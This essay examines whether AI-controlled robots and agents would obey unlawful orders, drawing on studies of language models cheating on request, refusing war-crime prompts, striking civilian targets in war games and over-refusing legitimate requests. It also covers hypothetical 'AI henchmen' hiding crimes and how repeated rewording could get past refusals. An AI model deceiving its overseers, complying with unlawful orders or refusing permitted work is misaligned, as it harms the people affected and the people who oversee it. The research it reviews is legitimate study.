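In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so cheating deprived the charity of money. GPT-4 complied with 61% of requests to cheat fully, and people complied with 26%. Köbis and colleagues put human compliance across the two tasks at roughly 25% to 40%. They suggest that people, unlike machines, feel moral discomfort when they cheat.

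The researchers also tested guardrails, short messages reminding the model to behave honestly. One said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a third banned misreporting outright. The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's instruction. Guardrails generally reduced compliance with requests to cheat, and the ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's instruction. GPT-4 refused most requests to cheat at dice under all six combinations of message and placement, but the guardrails had less effect on the newer models.

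The need for specific bans is a serious problem for a police force. A ban on misreporting die rolls is easy to write because the task offers only one way to cheat, but officers can misuse a robot in ways that nobody thought to list. The ban also worked best when it was placed next to the operator's own words, so the force would need software that adds it automatically and doesn't let operators edit it.

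These models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations ago, so current models may comply much more or less often. The finding about vague instructions should stay relevant longer, because it concerns the people who gave them. But it comes from a game played for cents, and an officer who orders force against a person faces stronger moral and legal deterrents than someone who lies about a die roll.

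### Tests with unlawful requests

Models refuse much more often when a request openly describes a war crime. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that breach the customary rules of humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and sent them to eight models. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8% for Mistral Large to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Most of the published examples are questions, such as how to terrorise a population into submission, rather than orders to a weapon. The scoring also counts as refusals some answers that a person would call correct. Asked whether guards could flog prisoners as a deterrent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that the law does not permit it. That is sound legal advice, but it does not show what the model would do if it controlled a machine and a guard ordered it to start. One prompt came closer to a real order by asking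 for a drone program that would find and attack hospitals. The models objected, but some still returned part of the code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes these refusals as encouraging but fragile, since they might not hold in longer exchanges or when models have more autonomy.

The models also differed in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% of the prompts but gave a reason for only 8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a reason for 80%. A standing instruction listing forbidden acts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of explanation from 25% to 98%. In police work, a stated reason would help an officer correct a mistaken refusal and give an investigator evidence that the officer had been warned.

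Each prompt in this test was a single message, but a commander can try again. If each rewording had the 11% success rate that the prompts had with Mistral Large, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 69% of the time. At GPT-4o's rate of 1.2%, the figure would be about 12%. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns from each refusal could do better than these figures suggest. A human subordinate would remember the earlier requests and grow suspicious, but a model that starts each conversation afresh would not, unless the designers made the system keep a record and lock after a refusal.

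Machines may also choose unlawful actions that nobody ordered. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises in which one language model played all six countries. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one such strike occurred in 16.7% of the runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with Llama 3.1.

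These figures make the models' individual choices look worse than they were. A run could contain up to 252 choices, and picking at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 fewer than one, so the models mostly avoided these targets. Drinkall also notes that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. But a system that makes hundreds of decisions can commit a serious crime even if it rarely chooses wrongly. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test could miss the worst behaviour.

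GPT-4o appears in all three studies. It refused 98.8% of the prompts that described war crimes, complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully at dice, and attacked civilian targets in about a third of the war games. A high refusal rate on one kind of task therefore does not reliably predict behaviour on another. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of 136 military scenarios, found that models' refusal rates did not track how well their decisions complied with the laws of war. Commercial models that users can reach only through the developer's service all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent scenarios set in the post-Soviet region.

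### Why a trained refusal is not a conscience

General Xu acted on what people usually call conscience when he refused to lead troops into Beijing. No simple rule required him to refuse. He judged the order by what it would do to people, and he cared enough about that to accept punishment.

A trained refusal can produce the same behaviour as a conscience in familiar cases without any moral judgement. A model that was weighing harm to civilians should give the same answer when the same violence is moved to another region. The pattern in *WARBENCH* suggests that the models were reacting partly to politically sensitive topics. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Arkin's governor as an artificial conscience, but the label fits a rule checker even less well, because the governor applies its rules and cannot judge whether they are just.

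A robot's lack of conscience has advantages as well as dangers. Lin and Ford point out that robot guards would not abuse prisoners out of cruelty, as human guards did at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They add that the same lack of feeling would suit a robot to torture, because it could monitor a prisoner's vital signs as well as a doctor can but would not be bound by a doctor's oath to do no harm. A built-in limit could do part of what the oath does, and it would not depend on courage or weaken under threats of prison.

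Human consciences differ from person to person, but copies of one model tend to respond to the same order in the same way. Twenty drones running the same model will therefore tend to all refuse an order or all obey it, and wording that gets one drone to obey an order it would otherwise refuse will probably work on the others.

### Limits that block the wrong people

A model trained to respect rules may also refuse to help people get round bad ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) created 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some rules were sound and included for comparison. In the other cases, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was unjust or absurd, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception. The authorities included governments, employers, landlords and military commanders.

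Eighteen model versions from seven families withheld help in 75.4% of the cases where breaking the rule was justified. The quality of the rule made some difference, since the models helped in 24.6% of these cases and in 4.2% of the cases with a sound rule. They discussed what might be wrong with the rule in 57.5% of the justified cases, but often withheld help anyway.

Some of this caution is reasonable. The 75.4% includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested a legal route, and many of the requests called for information that other people could use to do harm. But the models also withheld help on 59.6% of the requests that posed no such danger. A model that helps more often is not necessarily better at telling which requests are justified. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the justified requests, the highest share of any model, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade sound rules.

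In policing, a safeguard against rule-breaking could harm the people it should help. Suppose a commander tells staff to delete drone footage of an unlawful shooting, and an officer asks an AI assistant to help save a copy. A model that treats all rule-breaking alike would refuse, which would protect the commander. Even without firing a weapon, an AI system that obstructed evidence in this way would weaken accountability.

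Limits that block too much legitimate work also give a machine's owners a reason to remove them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written and considered legitimate. DeepSeek R1 refused 26% of them, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98%. The researchers work for a company that makes military AI. They picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so the rates for ordinary military work are probably lower.

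Even a much more accurate limit would produce mostly false alarms if unlawful orders are rare. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a limit blocks 99% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would correctly block 99 and wrongly block 1,998. Only about one refusal in 21 would involve an unlawful order, and officers would soon learn to treat refusals as faults. The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is a reason to prefer limits on a few grave actions, such as using force, over limits that screen everything a robot does. An owner who tires of a model's trained refusals can have most of them removed, as FitzGerald and colleagues demonstrated with a military model.

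## Whether obedient robots leave a gap in accountability

If owners can remove a robot's limits, the law has to deter misuse by punishing it afterwards. Nobody can send a robot to prison, so a person has to answer for what it does. Some philosophers think that certain machines create a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrong but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the idea comes from Andreas Matthias, who had in mind machines that learn and so behave in ways neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict.

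### Sparrow's argument about unpredictable weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied the idea to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. Its software recognizes the surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

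Sparrow's argument has four premises: someone must be responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, the programmer cannot be, the commander cannot be, and the machine cannot be. If all four hold, using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow bases the requirement of responsibility on respect for the people killed. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, he writes, and their families deserve to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot punish war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

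Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that what matters most is whether robots distribute the risks of war fairly. If a robot put civilians in less danger than soldiers would, that might justify using it even if nobody was to blame for some of the deaths. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that trials after the event are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, quotes their argument and rejects it, arguing that nobody should deploy a weapon without a clear chain of accountability. John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can be desirable because they spare people tragic choices. That may be true when every option is terrible, but someone who gives an unlawful order could have chosen not to give it.

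Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers could not foresee, and he compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their adult children do. Simpson and Müller respond by using the idea of a "tolerance level" for engineered systems to explain who is to blame for malfunctions. For a police drone, the manufacturer might answer for failures above an agreed rate, and whoever approved that rate might answer for the rest.

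The commander is a more obvious person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that this holds for existing weapons. But he argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's order determines what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer. Himmelreich (2019) objects that this wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether the weapon does unjustified harm. Wood (2024) likewise thinks that in almost all cases someone is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for everything that follows from it.

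Criminal liability is harder to establish, because most serious crimes require intent or knowledge. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a machine acting at high speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. A commander could therefore be morally responsible for an attack and still escape conviction.

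Sparrow argues that holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if punishing it does, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Destroying a robot would not punish it unless it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats it as a real possibility that robots could be responsible and deserve punishment. Still, for today's police robots, the claim that the machine cannot be held responsible is the safest of Sparrow's premises.

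Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them fully, but are too young to bear full responsibility. His argument applies only to machines in this middle ground. He writes that if a machine has little or no autonomy, whoever put it in a position to act is responsible for what it does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides philosophers into "fatalists", who think the accountability gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. Their dispute is about machines whose behaviour people cannot predict.

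### What is lost when the robot obeys

A perfectly obedient robot does exactly what its user orders, so that user is directly responsible for what it does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this as the normal way of thinking about tools, in which people usually blame the operator for what a gun or a car does, and sometimes the manufacturer if it fails to work as specified. A president who orders an obedient robot to kill a rival is as guilty as one who shoots the rival in person.

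But knowing whom to blame is only part of accountability. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four responsibility gaps identified by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci:

- Nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm.
- The people involved cannot explain a decision to others.
- Citizens get no explanation from public officials or institutions.
- Nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

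When an obedient robot causes harm, the person who gave the order is clearly to blame. But that person may also be the only one who could have prevented the harm or who can explain it to the public.

Replacing a human subordinate with an obedient robot removes the chance that the subordinate will refuse an order. However, a commander who can turn to someone else can often get past a single refusal, as Calley did at My Lai.

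Replacing a human subordinate with a robot also removes a witness. A subordinate knows what the order was and who gave it, and can tell a journalist, an investigator or a court, as Paul Meadlo did after obeying Calley.

Replacing a human subordinate with an obedient robot removes someone whom courts could punish. Fear of prison gives people a reason to refuse illegal orders, and those who obey may later testify against their superior in return for a lighter sentence. If the superior is dead, abroad or legally protected, a court can still convict the people who carried out the order. *Law-Following AI* (2025) points out that AI henchmen would have no selfish reason to accept such a plea bargain, and that their memory might be erasable.

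A built-in limit could let a robot refuse an order, as a human subordinate can, and a secure recording could partly replace the subordinate's testimony, but neither would give a court a subordinate to punish.

### One unlawful order carried out in three ways

Suppose a police chief wants to keep an opposition candidate out of sight until after an election. Nobody suspects her of a crime, and no judge has issued a warrant. The chief orders that she be seized at home at night and held in an empty warehouse. He could send six officers, have one operator do it with a remote-controlled robot, or type the order into an autonomous robot that plans and carries out the operation. Today's police robots could not do this, so assume both robots can hold a person and put her in a van, and that neither has a built-in limit that would stop it.

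| | Six officers | Remote-controlled robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew beforehand | The chief and the officers | The chief and the operator | The chief |
| Who could have stopped it | The chief, or officers who refused, stalled or warned the candidate | The chief or the operator | The chief, or anyone who found out in time and could switch the robot off |
| Whom prosecutors can charge | The chief and the officers who took part | The chief and the operator | The chief |
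| What evidence remains | The candidate's account, the memories of seven people, and any messages or video | The candidate's account, the memories of two people, and any control logs and video that the force kept | The candidate's account, the chief's memory, and any order log and sensor data that the force kept |

The table assumes that the officers and the operator know the order is unlawful. If the chief shows them a forged warrant, they may believe they are making a lawful arrest, and a court might not convict them. But the officers would still have reason to become suspicious when they heard the candidate ask what she had done and noticed that they were driving to a warehouse instead of a police station. The operator might notice the same things if the camera and microphone were good enough. The autonomous robot would complete the task even if its sensors recorded all of this.

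Prosecutors can charge the chief in all three cases, but proving his guilt becomes harder as fewer people take part. With six officers, they can offer one a lighter sentence for testifying, and each officer has to worry that a colleague will accept first. With one operator, they have nobody else to turn to if the operator stays loyal. With the autonomous robot, they may depend entirely on the order log. If the chief deletes it, the candidate can say that a robot took her but may not be able to say who sent it. The chief clearly deserves the blame but may escape it because nobody can prove his guilt, whereas Sparrow worried that nobody would deserve the blame.

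The chief could also give a vaguer order, such as "make sure she doesn't appear in public before the vote". Köbis and colleagues found that people are more willing to ask machines for dishonest results when they do not have to spell out the dishonesty. If the autonomous robot then chose to abduct her, the chief could say that he never asked for that. *Law-Following AI* warns that an AI henchman might even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Vague orders therefore bring back a version of Sparrow's problem, even though the robot is loyal. A prosecutor could argue that giving such a goal to a machine without limits is reckless, but recklessness would be harder to prove than a direct order to abduct someone.

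### When punishment misses the person responsible

Proving who gave an order may not be enough to hold that person accountable, because official immunity protects officials from some lawsuits or prosecutions over acts they carry out in office. In the United States, people can sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, but *Law-Following AI* notes that immunity often protects these officials, and protects federal officers even more. When a lawsuit does succeed, the government often pays the damages. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.

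An obedient robot can't be punished for carrying out an unlawful order, so responsibility goes straight to the person at the top, who may have the strongest legal protection. The lack of a subordinate to punish is more serious when that person has immunity. Members of a human squad who carried out a president's unlawful order would not share the president's immunity, so they would have more reason to refuse. This safeguard is imperfect, because a president can pardon people for federal crimes.

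Immunity can also leave a victim with nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI* describes a prisoner who will lose some of his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he cannot sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant law. He also cannot sue the state if it has immunity, and the medical staff acted on a forged note. The AI warden acts on its own initiative, so this case is closer to Sparrow's than to the obedient robot's. If a human official had ordered the forgery, the prisoner could try to sue that official, but would have to prove the order and get past any immunity.

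Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls wrongly on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car, a modified Volvo, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Volvo's automatic braking was off because Uber's software was driving. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty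 to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misread the situation and stalled the plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. But the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

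This does not happen after every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software, not to the technicians. Elish notes that the press reported these accidents only after months of investigation, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients told them they were in pain. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she thinks those perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

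The operator of a police robot could easily become a moral crumple zone. Suppose the chief tells the operator that a judge has approved the candidate's arrest, and the control screen shows a false authorisation. When video of the seizure becomes public, the chief can claim that the operator acted alone. The operator would deserve punishment if they knew the truth, but not if they had been deceived. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that commanders may use machines as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. This will be easier if they can blame an operator.

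### Whether using a robot is ordinary delegation

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) denies that robots raise much of a new philosophical problem. He argues that deploying a robot is much like sending a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case someone hands a task to an agent they do not directly control, and law and morality already have rules for this. He cites the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who thinks the law can hold users of autonomous weapons responsible as it does the masterminds of crimes. On this view, the police chief is guilty of the abduction whether he uses officers or a robot.

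That is right about the chief, but ordinary delegation also places duties on the person who receives the task. *Law-Following AI* explains that under American law, an agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions and cannot escape personal liability by pointing to them. A lawyer who forges evidence at a client's request can go to prison with the client. These rules protect other people when someone delegates a crime, but they have no effect on a robot without built-in limits.

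MacIntosh might reply that an institution can work well even if some of its parts cannot make moral judgements. He points out that nobody expects each person in the justice system to be able to do every job in it. A robot that never refuses might therefore be acceptable if judges and prosecutors reliably dealt with unlawful orders. This is a good answer when a junior officer misuses a robot and the courts are independent, but a poor one when the person giving the orders can also obstruct the courts.

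MacIntosh also wants robots to do more than obey. He hopes they will apply the law without bias, anger or exhaustion. In a civil war, for example, he would sometimes rather send robots than arm one side, whose fighters might use the weapons to take revenge. A robot that applied the law this way would not seize the candidate without a warrant, so his argument supports robots with built-in limits better than it supports robots that do whatever the chief tells them. He also concedes that a robot that blindly obeyed the law would not fully understand it, because people sometimes ought to break a law.

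### Whether robots make better witnesses

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, suggest that robots could make abuse easier to detect. They describe robots as potential "objective, unblinking observers" that would report unethical behaviour to command and discourage soldiers from committing atrocities. Loyalty within a squad sometimes leads soldiers to cover up for one another, they note, and a robot would not have that motive.

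All six officers in the example might agree to say that the candidate came willingly, and video could prove them wrong. This weakens the claim that replacing people with robots removes witnesses.

But a report to command does not help when the commander gave the unlawful order. In the example, the robot's report would go to the police chief, who could delete it. He might not need to, since some police forces, such as New York's, do not keep the video from their ground robots. Hugh Thompson's superiors suppressed his report on My Lai, but he still remembered what he had seen. Video of the seizure might also show what the robot did but not who ordered it, so investigators would need a record of the order as well.

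A robot could provide better evidence than six loyal officers if it automatically sent its video and a copy of each order to a court or another independent body, and the police could not alter or switch off the recording. Lin and colleagues worry that a rogue officer might override a robot's programming, and they call for procedural and technical safeguards. The recording system would need them too. Even a perfect recording would not make the robot refuse an order, although a live one might help someone rescue the candidate. People planning a covert operation would have good reason to choose a robot that keeps no record.

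## Covert operations, secrecy and deniability

A government that plans to deny an operation wants no evidence of who ordered it, but a legislature needs that evidence to control such operations. American law lets the government deny a covert operation in public, while requiring the president to approve it in writing and tell a few members of Congress. In practice, this arrangement has depended heavily on people inside the operation who object or talk, and an operation that uses robots could involve fewer such people.

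### How American law controls covert action

Congress wrote most of the current rules, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, in 1991. Before a covert operation starts, the president must issue a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. The president cannot use a finding to approve something that has already happened or to authorise a breach of the Constitution or a federal statute. The president must name in the finding every government agency that will take a significant part and state whether outsiders will help. No agency may spend money on the operation without a finding.

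The president must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees of both houses before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or delay telling anyone in Congress, but must give reasons. If only the leaders are told, the president must, within 180 days, either give all committee members access to the finding or give new reasons for restricting it, and can keep renewing the restriction. The committees cannot veto the operation. According to PolicyRisk's summary of a neighbouring section, intelligence activities can start without the committees' approval, although the president must promptly tell them about any that are illegal.

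These rules may not cover some uses of robots. They apply to attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role, but not to traditional military activities, so a military drone strike may need no finding. The president must also report significant changes to an approved operation, and the factors for judging significance include whether a change risks lives or expands existing authorities. Replacing a human operator with software is not one of the listed factors, so government lawyers could argue that it needs no new report. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not fill this gap, because it does not bind the CIA.

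Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, bans assassination by anyone working for the US government but does not define the word. In an influential 1989 memorandum, the Army lawyer W. Hays Parks concluded that the ban does not cover killing enemy combatants in war or killing in self-defence. Later administrations used similar reasoning to justify drone strikes. A president can also change the order without Congress's approval.

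Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing from inside the agencies. The CIA's inspector general needs Senate confirmation and can look at records that outsiders never see. But the CIA's director can block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. In 2020 President Donald Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint about Trump.

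British ministers have more legal power over covert action than the American president. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be crimes or civil wrongs under British law, whereas an American presidential finding cannot override a statute. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, reviews ministers' authorisations, and no American court does the same for covert action. A parliamentary committee also oversees the British agencies, though ministers can withhold some information from it.

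### Insiders who object or talk

Reagan's secret arms sales to Iran show that reporting rules achieve little when a president chooses to ignore them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the CIA's director agreed in 1986 to tell the Senate committee before an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment. Several months earlier, Reagan had reportedly signed a finding that authorised missile transfers to Iran, and Congress did not know about it. A Lebanese magazine revealed the sales that November. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, later testified that he had torn up an earlier finding, which was meant to approve one shipment retroactively. People who had handled that finding could still describe it.

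A related operation, which supplied rebels in Nicaragua, began to unravel when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane in October 1986. Eugene Hasenfus, the only surviving crew member, told reporters that he believed he was working for the CIA. If the plane had been a drone, the Nicaraguans would have had the wreckage but nobody to question.

Insiders also helped to expose abuse in the CIA's secret prisons after 2001. The agency's inspector general began a review in January 2003, after hearing that some staff feared the treatment of prisoners at one site violated human rights. The CIA had filmed some of the interrogations, and the recordings could have been better evidence than anyone's memory. But in 2005 a senior CIA officer had 92 of the tapes destroyed. A special prosecutor investigated the destruction and charged nobody.

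The number of people who know a secret matters more as time passes. Suppose each person who knows about a crime has a 2% chance of revealing it each year, independently of the others. Over ten years, a secret that 20 people know has about a 98% chance of coming out, while a secret that one person knows has about an 18% chance. The 2% is invented, and the chances may not be independent, because members of a loyal unit may all stay silent for the same reasons. But a robot adds to the chance of a leak only if it keeps a record that someone can find.

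### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

On 27 November 2020, a machine gun hidden in a parked pickup truck killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israeli and Western intelligence regarded as the central figure in Iran's nuclear weapons work. ProPublica attributes the killing to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in an investigation that draws on anonymous interviews with ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials. Euronews' *Report links Israel's Mossad to 2020 assassination of top Iranian nuclear scientist* (2025) notes that Israel has never publicly claimed responsibility.

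The New York Times published a detailed account of Fakhrizadeh's killing in September 2021. The Media Line's *Mossad Used Remote-controlled Gun To Kill Iranian Scientist* reports that the account was based on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials, and that the gunman was watching a screen more than 1,000 miles away. The link to the gun was delayed by about 1.6 seconds, and Futurism reports that AI corrected the aim for this delay and for the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car. *Distance Killing*, an article on an AI education site, reports that the system also corrected for recoil. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 13 metres in 1.6 seconds, so without the correction the gunman would have aimed at a place the car had already left.

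On this account the gun was not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target and fired. ProPublica gives AI a larger role, reporting that AI-enhanced facial recognition helped to direct the gun. An Iranian general, Ali Fadavi, also claimed that the attackers used AI and face recognition, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Says ‘Smart Satellite-Controlled Machine Gun’ Killed Top Nuclear Scientist* (2020). If software helped to identify Fakhrizadeh, a mistake by the software could have led the gunman to shoot someone else.

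People made the decisions during the attack. The Jerusalem Post reports that the first shots hit Fakhrizadeh in his car, and that the commanders thought he might survive. They continued the operation, although this increased the risk that Iranian forces would find their agents. Fakhrizadeh got out of the car wounded, and the gun fired again and killed him. ProPublica reports that David Barnea, who later became head of the Mossad, oversaw the attack. According to a source quoted by Israel Hayom (2021), Israel sounded out Washington beforehand but did not ask for permission. The Mossad answers directly to Israel's prime minister, but no public document shows which politicians approved the killing.

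At first, many outsiders doubted that the killers had used a remote-controlled gun. Experts quoted in The Media Line's *Satellite-Operated Ambush in Iran Feasible, But Not Likely, Experts Say* thought Iran's story possible but improbable. Yoav Galant, a member of Israel's security cabinet, said he did not know whether such technology existed. Ednews' *Mossad assassinated Iran’s chief nuke scientist with remote AI gun* (2021), which reprints a Jerusalem Post article, reports that most senior Israeli defence analysts had suspected that the story was false and meant to protect a team on the ground. But the explosives meant to destroy the gun had partly failed, so Iranian investigators could work out what had happened.

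The use of a remote-controlled gun is now well established, since Iranian officials and Israeli intelligence sources both describe one. The details of the AI are less certain because they come mainly from anonymous officials and an Iranian general, and both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Israel's spies gain from looking unstoppable, and a very advanced weapon helps excuse the failure of Iran's guards. The accounts also conflict about who took part. The Jewish Chronicle reported that the team of more than 20 included Israelis, while ProPublica's sources said that the agents who set up the gun were all Iranians or citizens of third countries.

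The remote gun did not keep the operation secret, because many people had helped to prepare it and some of them, or their superiors, talked. Yossi Cohen, who led the Mossad at the time, reconstructs the killing in his memoir, according to Quillette's *The Honour and the Duty* (2025). But insiders talked mostly to celebrate the operation, so their disclosures did not lead to accountability. Israeli censors decide how much a former spy chief can publish, and anonymous sources do not have to answer questions in court. The people punished were far less senior. In June 2025 Iran hanged three men, reportedly for smuggling in equipment for the killing, after trials that human rights groups condemned as unfair.

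### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, in an operation called Spiderweb. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries. The roofs opened by remote control near the bases and the drones flew out. Russian media reported that the drivers thought they were delivering ordinary cabins.

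President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. A few days later the SBU said the drones combined AI with manual control. It said that when some drones lost their signal, AI took over and flew them along a planned route, and the warhead exploded automatically on reaching its target. Other reports described software trained on images of Soviet-era bombers to find their weak points.

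AI therefore mattered most when a pilot lost contact with a drone and could no longer call off the attack. Ukrainian officials had already chosen the targets, and attacking bombers in wartime is generally lawful, so there was no unlawful order to refuse. But a drone that continues its attack after losing contact would also continue if its commander had chosen a hospital, or if ambulances had arrived at the target after takeoff.

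Ukraine prepared the attack in secret but claimed it the same day and released video, so it was not covert in the sense of an operation that the government plans to deny. Zelensky said he had supervised the operation with the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, who ran it. Publicity helped Ukraine by showing its allies and Russia what it could do.

Satellite images and Russian statements confirm that the attack happened and destroyed aircraft, but its scale is less certain. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The account of what the AI did comes largely from the SBU, and outsiders cannot tell from the video how many drones finished their flights without a pilot.

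A government can also change its mind about secrecy. Jewish World Review's *Operation Narnia details* notes that Israel had kept its earlier killings of Iranian scientists deniable, but in June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear scientists openly. Robots make denial easier because the other side may have no captured pilot or gunman to show on television, but a government that uses them can still acknowledge the operation.

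### Why AI henchmen would make denial easier

*Law-Following AI* argues that AI henchmen would be especially useful to people with something to hide. An AI henchman would have no selfish reason to testify, and its memory might be erasable. It could also work from another country, use software that hides its identity, and fabricate or destroy evidence. It might even hide its crimes from its principal. The article compares this to middle managers who break the law to meet their targets and hide it from senior executives.

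An AI henchman would break the law only when it expected the benefit to its principal to outweigh the harm from being caught. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because being stopped would put the whole business at risk. If the principal would gain 10 units from a crime and lose 100 from exposure, the henchman would commit it only if the chance of exposure was below 10%. Secrecy lowers that chance and official immunity reduces the loss, so an AI henchman would be most willing to break the law in covert work for senior officials. It could also lower the chance of exposure by destroying evidence, which gives it a reason to follow one crime with another.

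A government might also commit abuses that nobody recognises as an operation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the US tax authority that choose political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a deliberate decision. Each audit might look routine, and a victim who went to court would have trouble proving the motive.

AI agents may not keep secrets so well. Developers may fail to make them perfectly loyal. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report serious wrongdoing by its users to the authorities or the press. If investigators seized an AI agent before anyone wiped it, they could inspect its files and question copies of it thousands of times, whereas a human suspect can stay silent. Even after someone erases an agent's memory, copies of its messages may remain with a cloud company or in other computers' records. These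 traces help only if someone outside the principal's control can get them, which is harder when the principal runs the government's computers.

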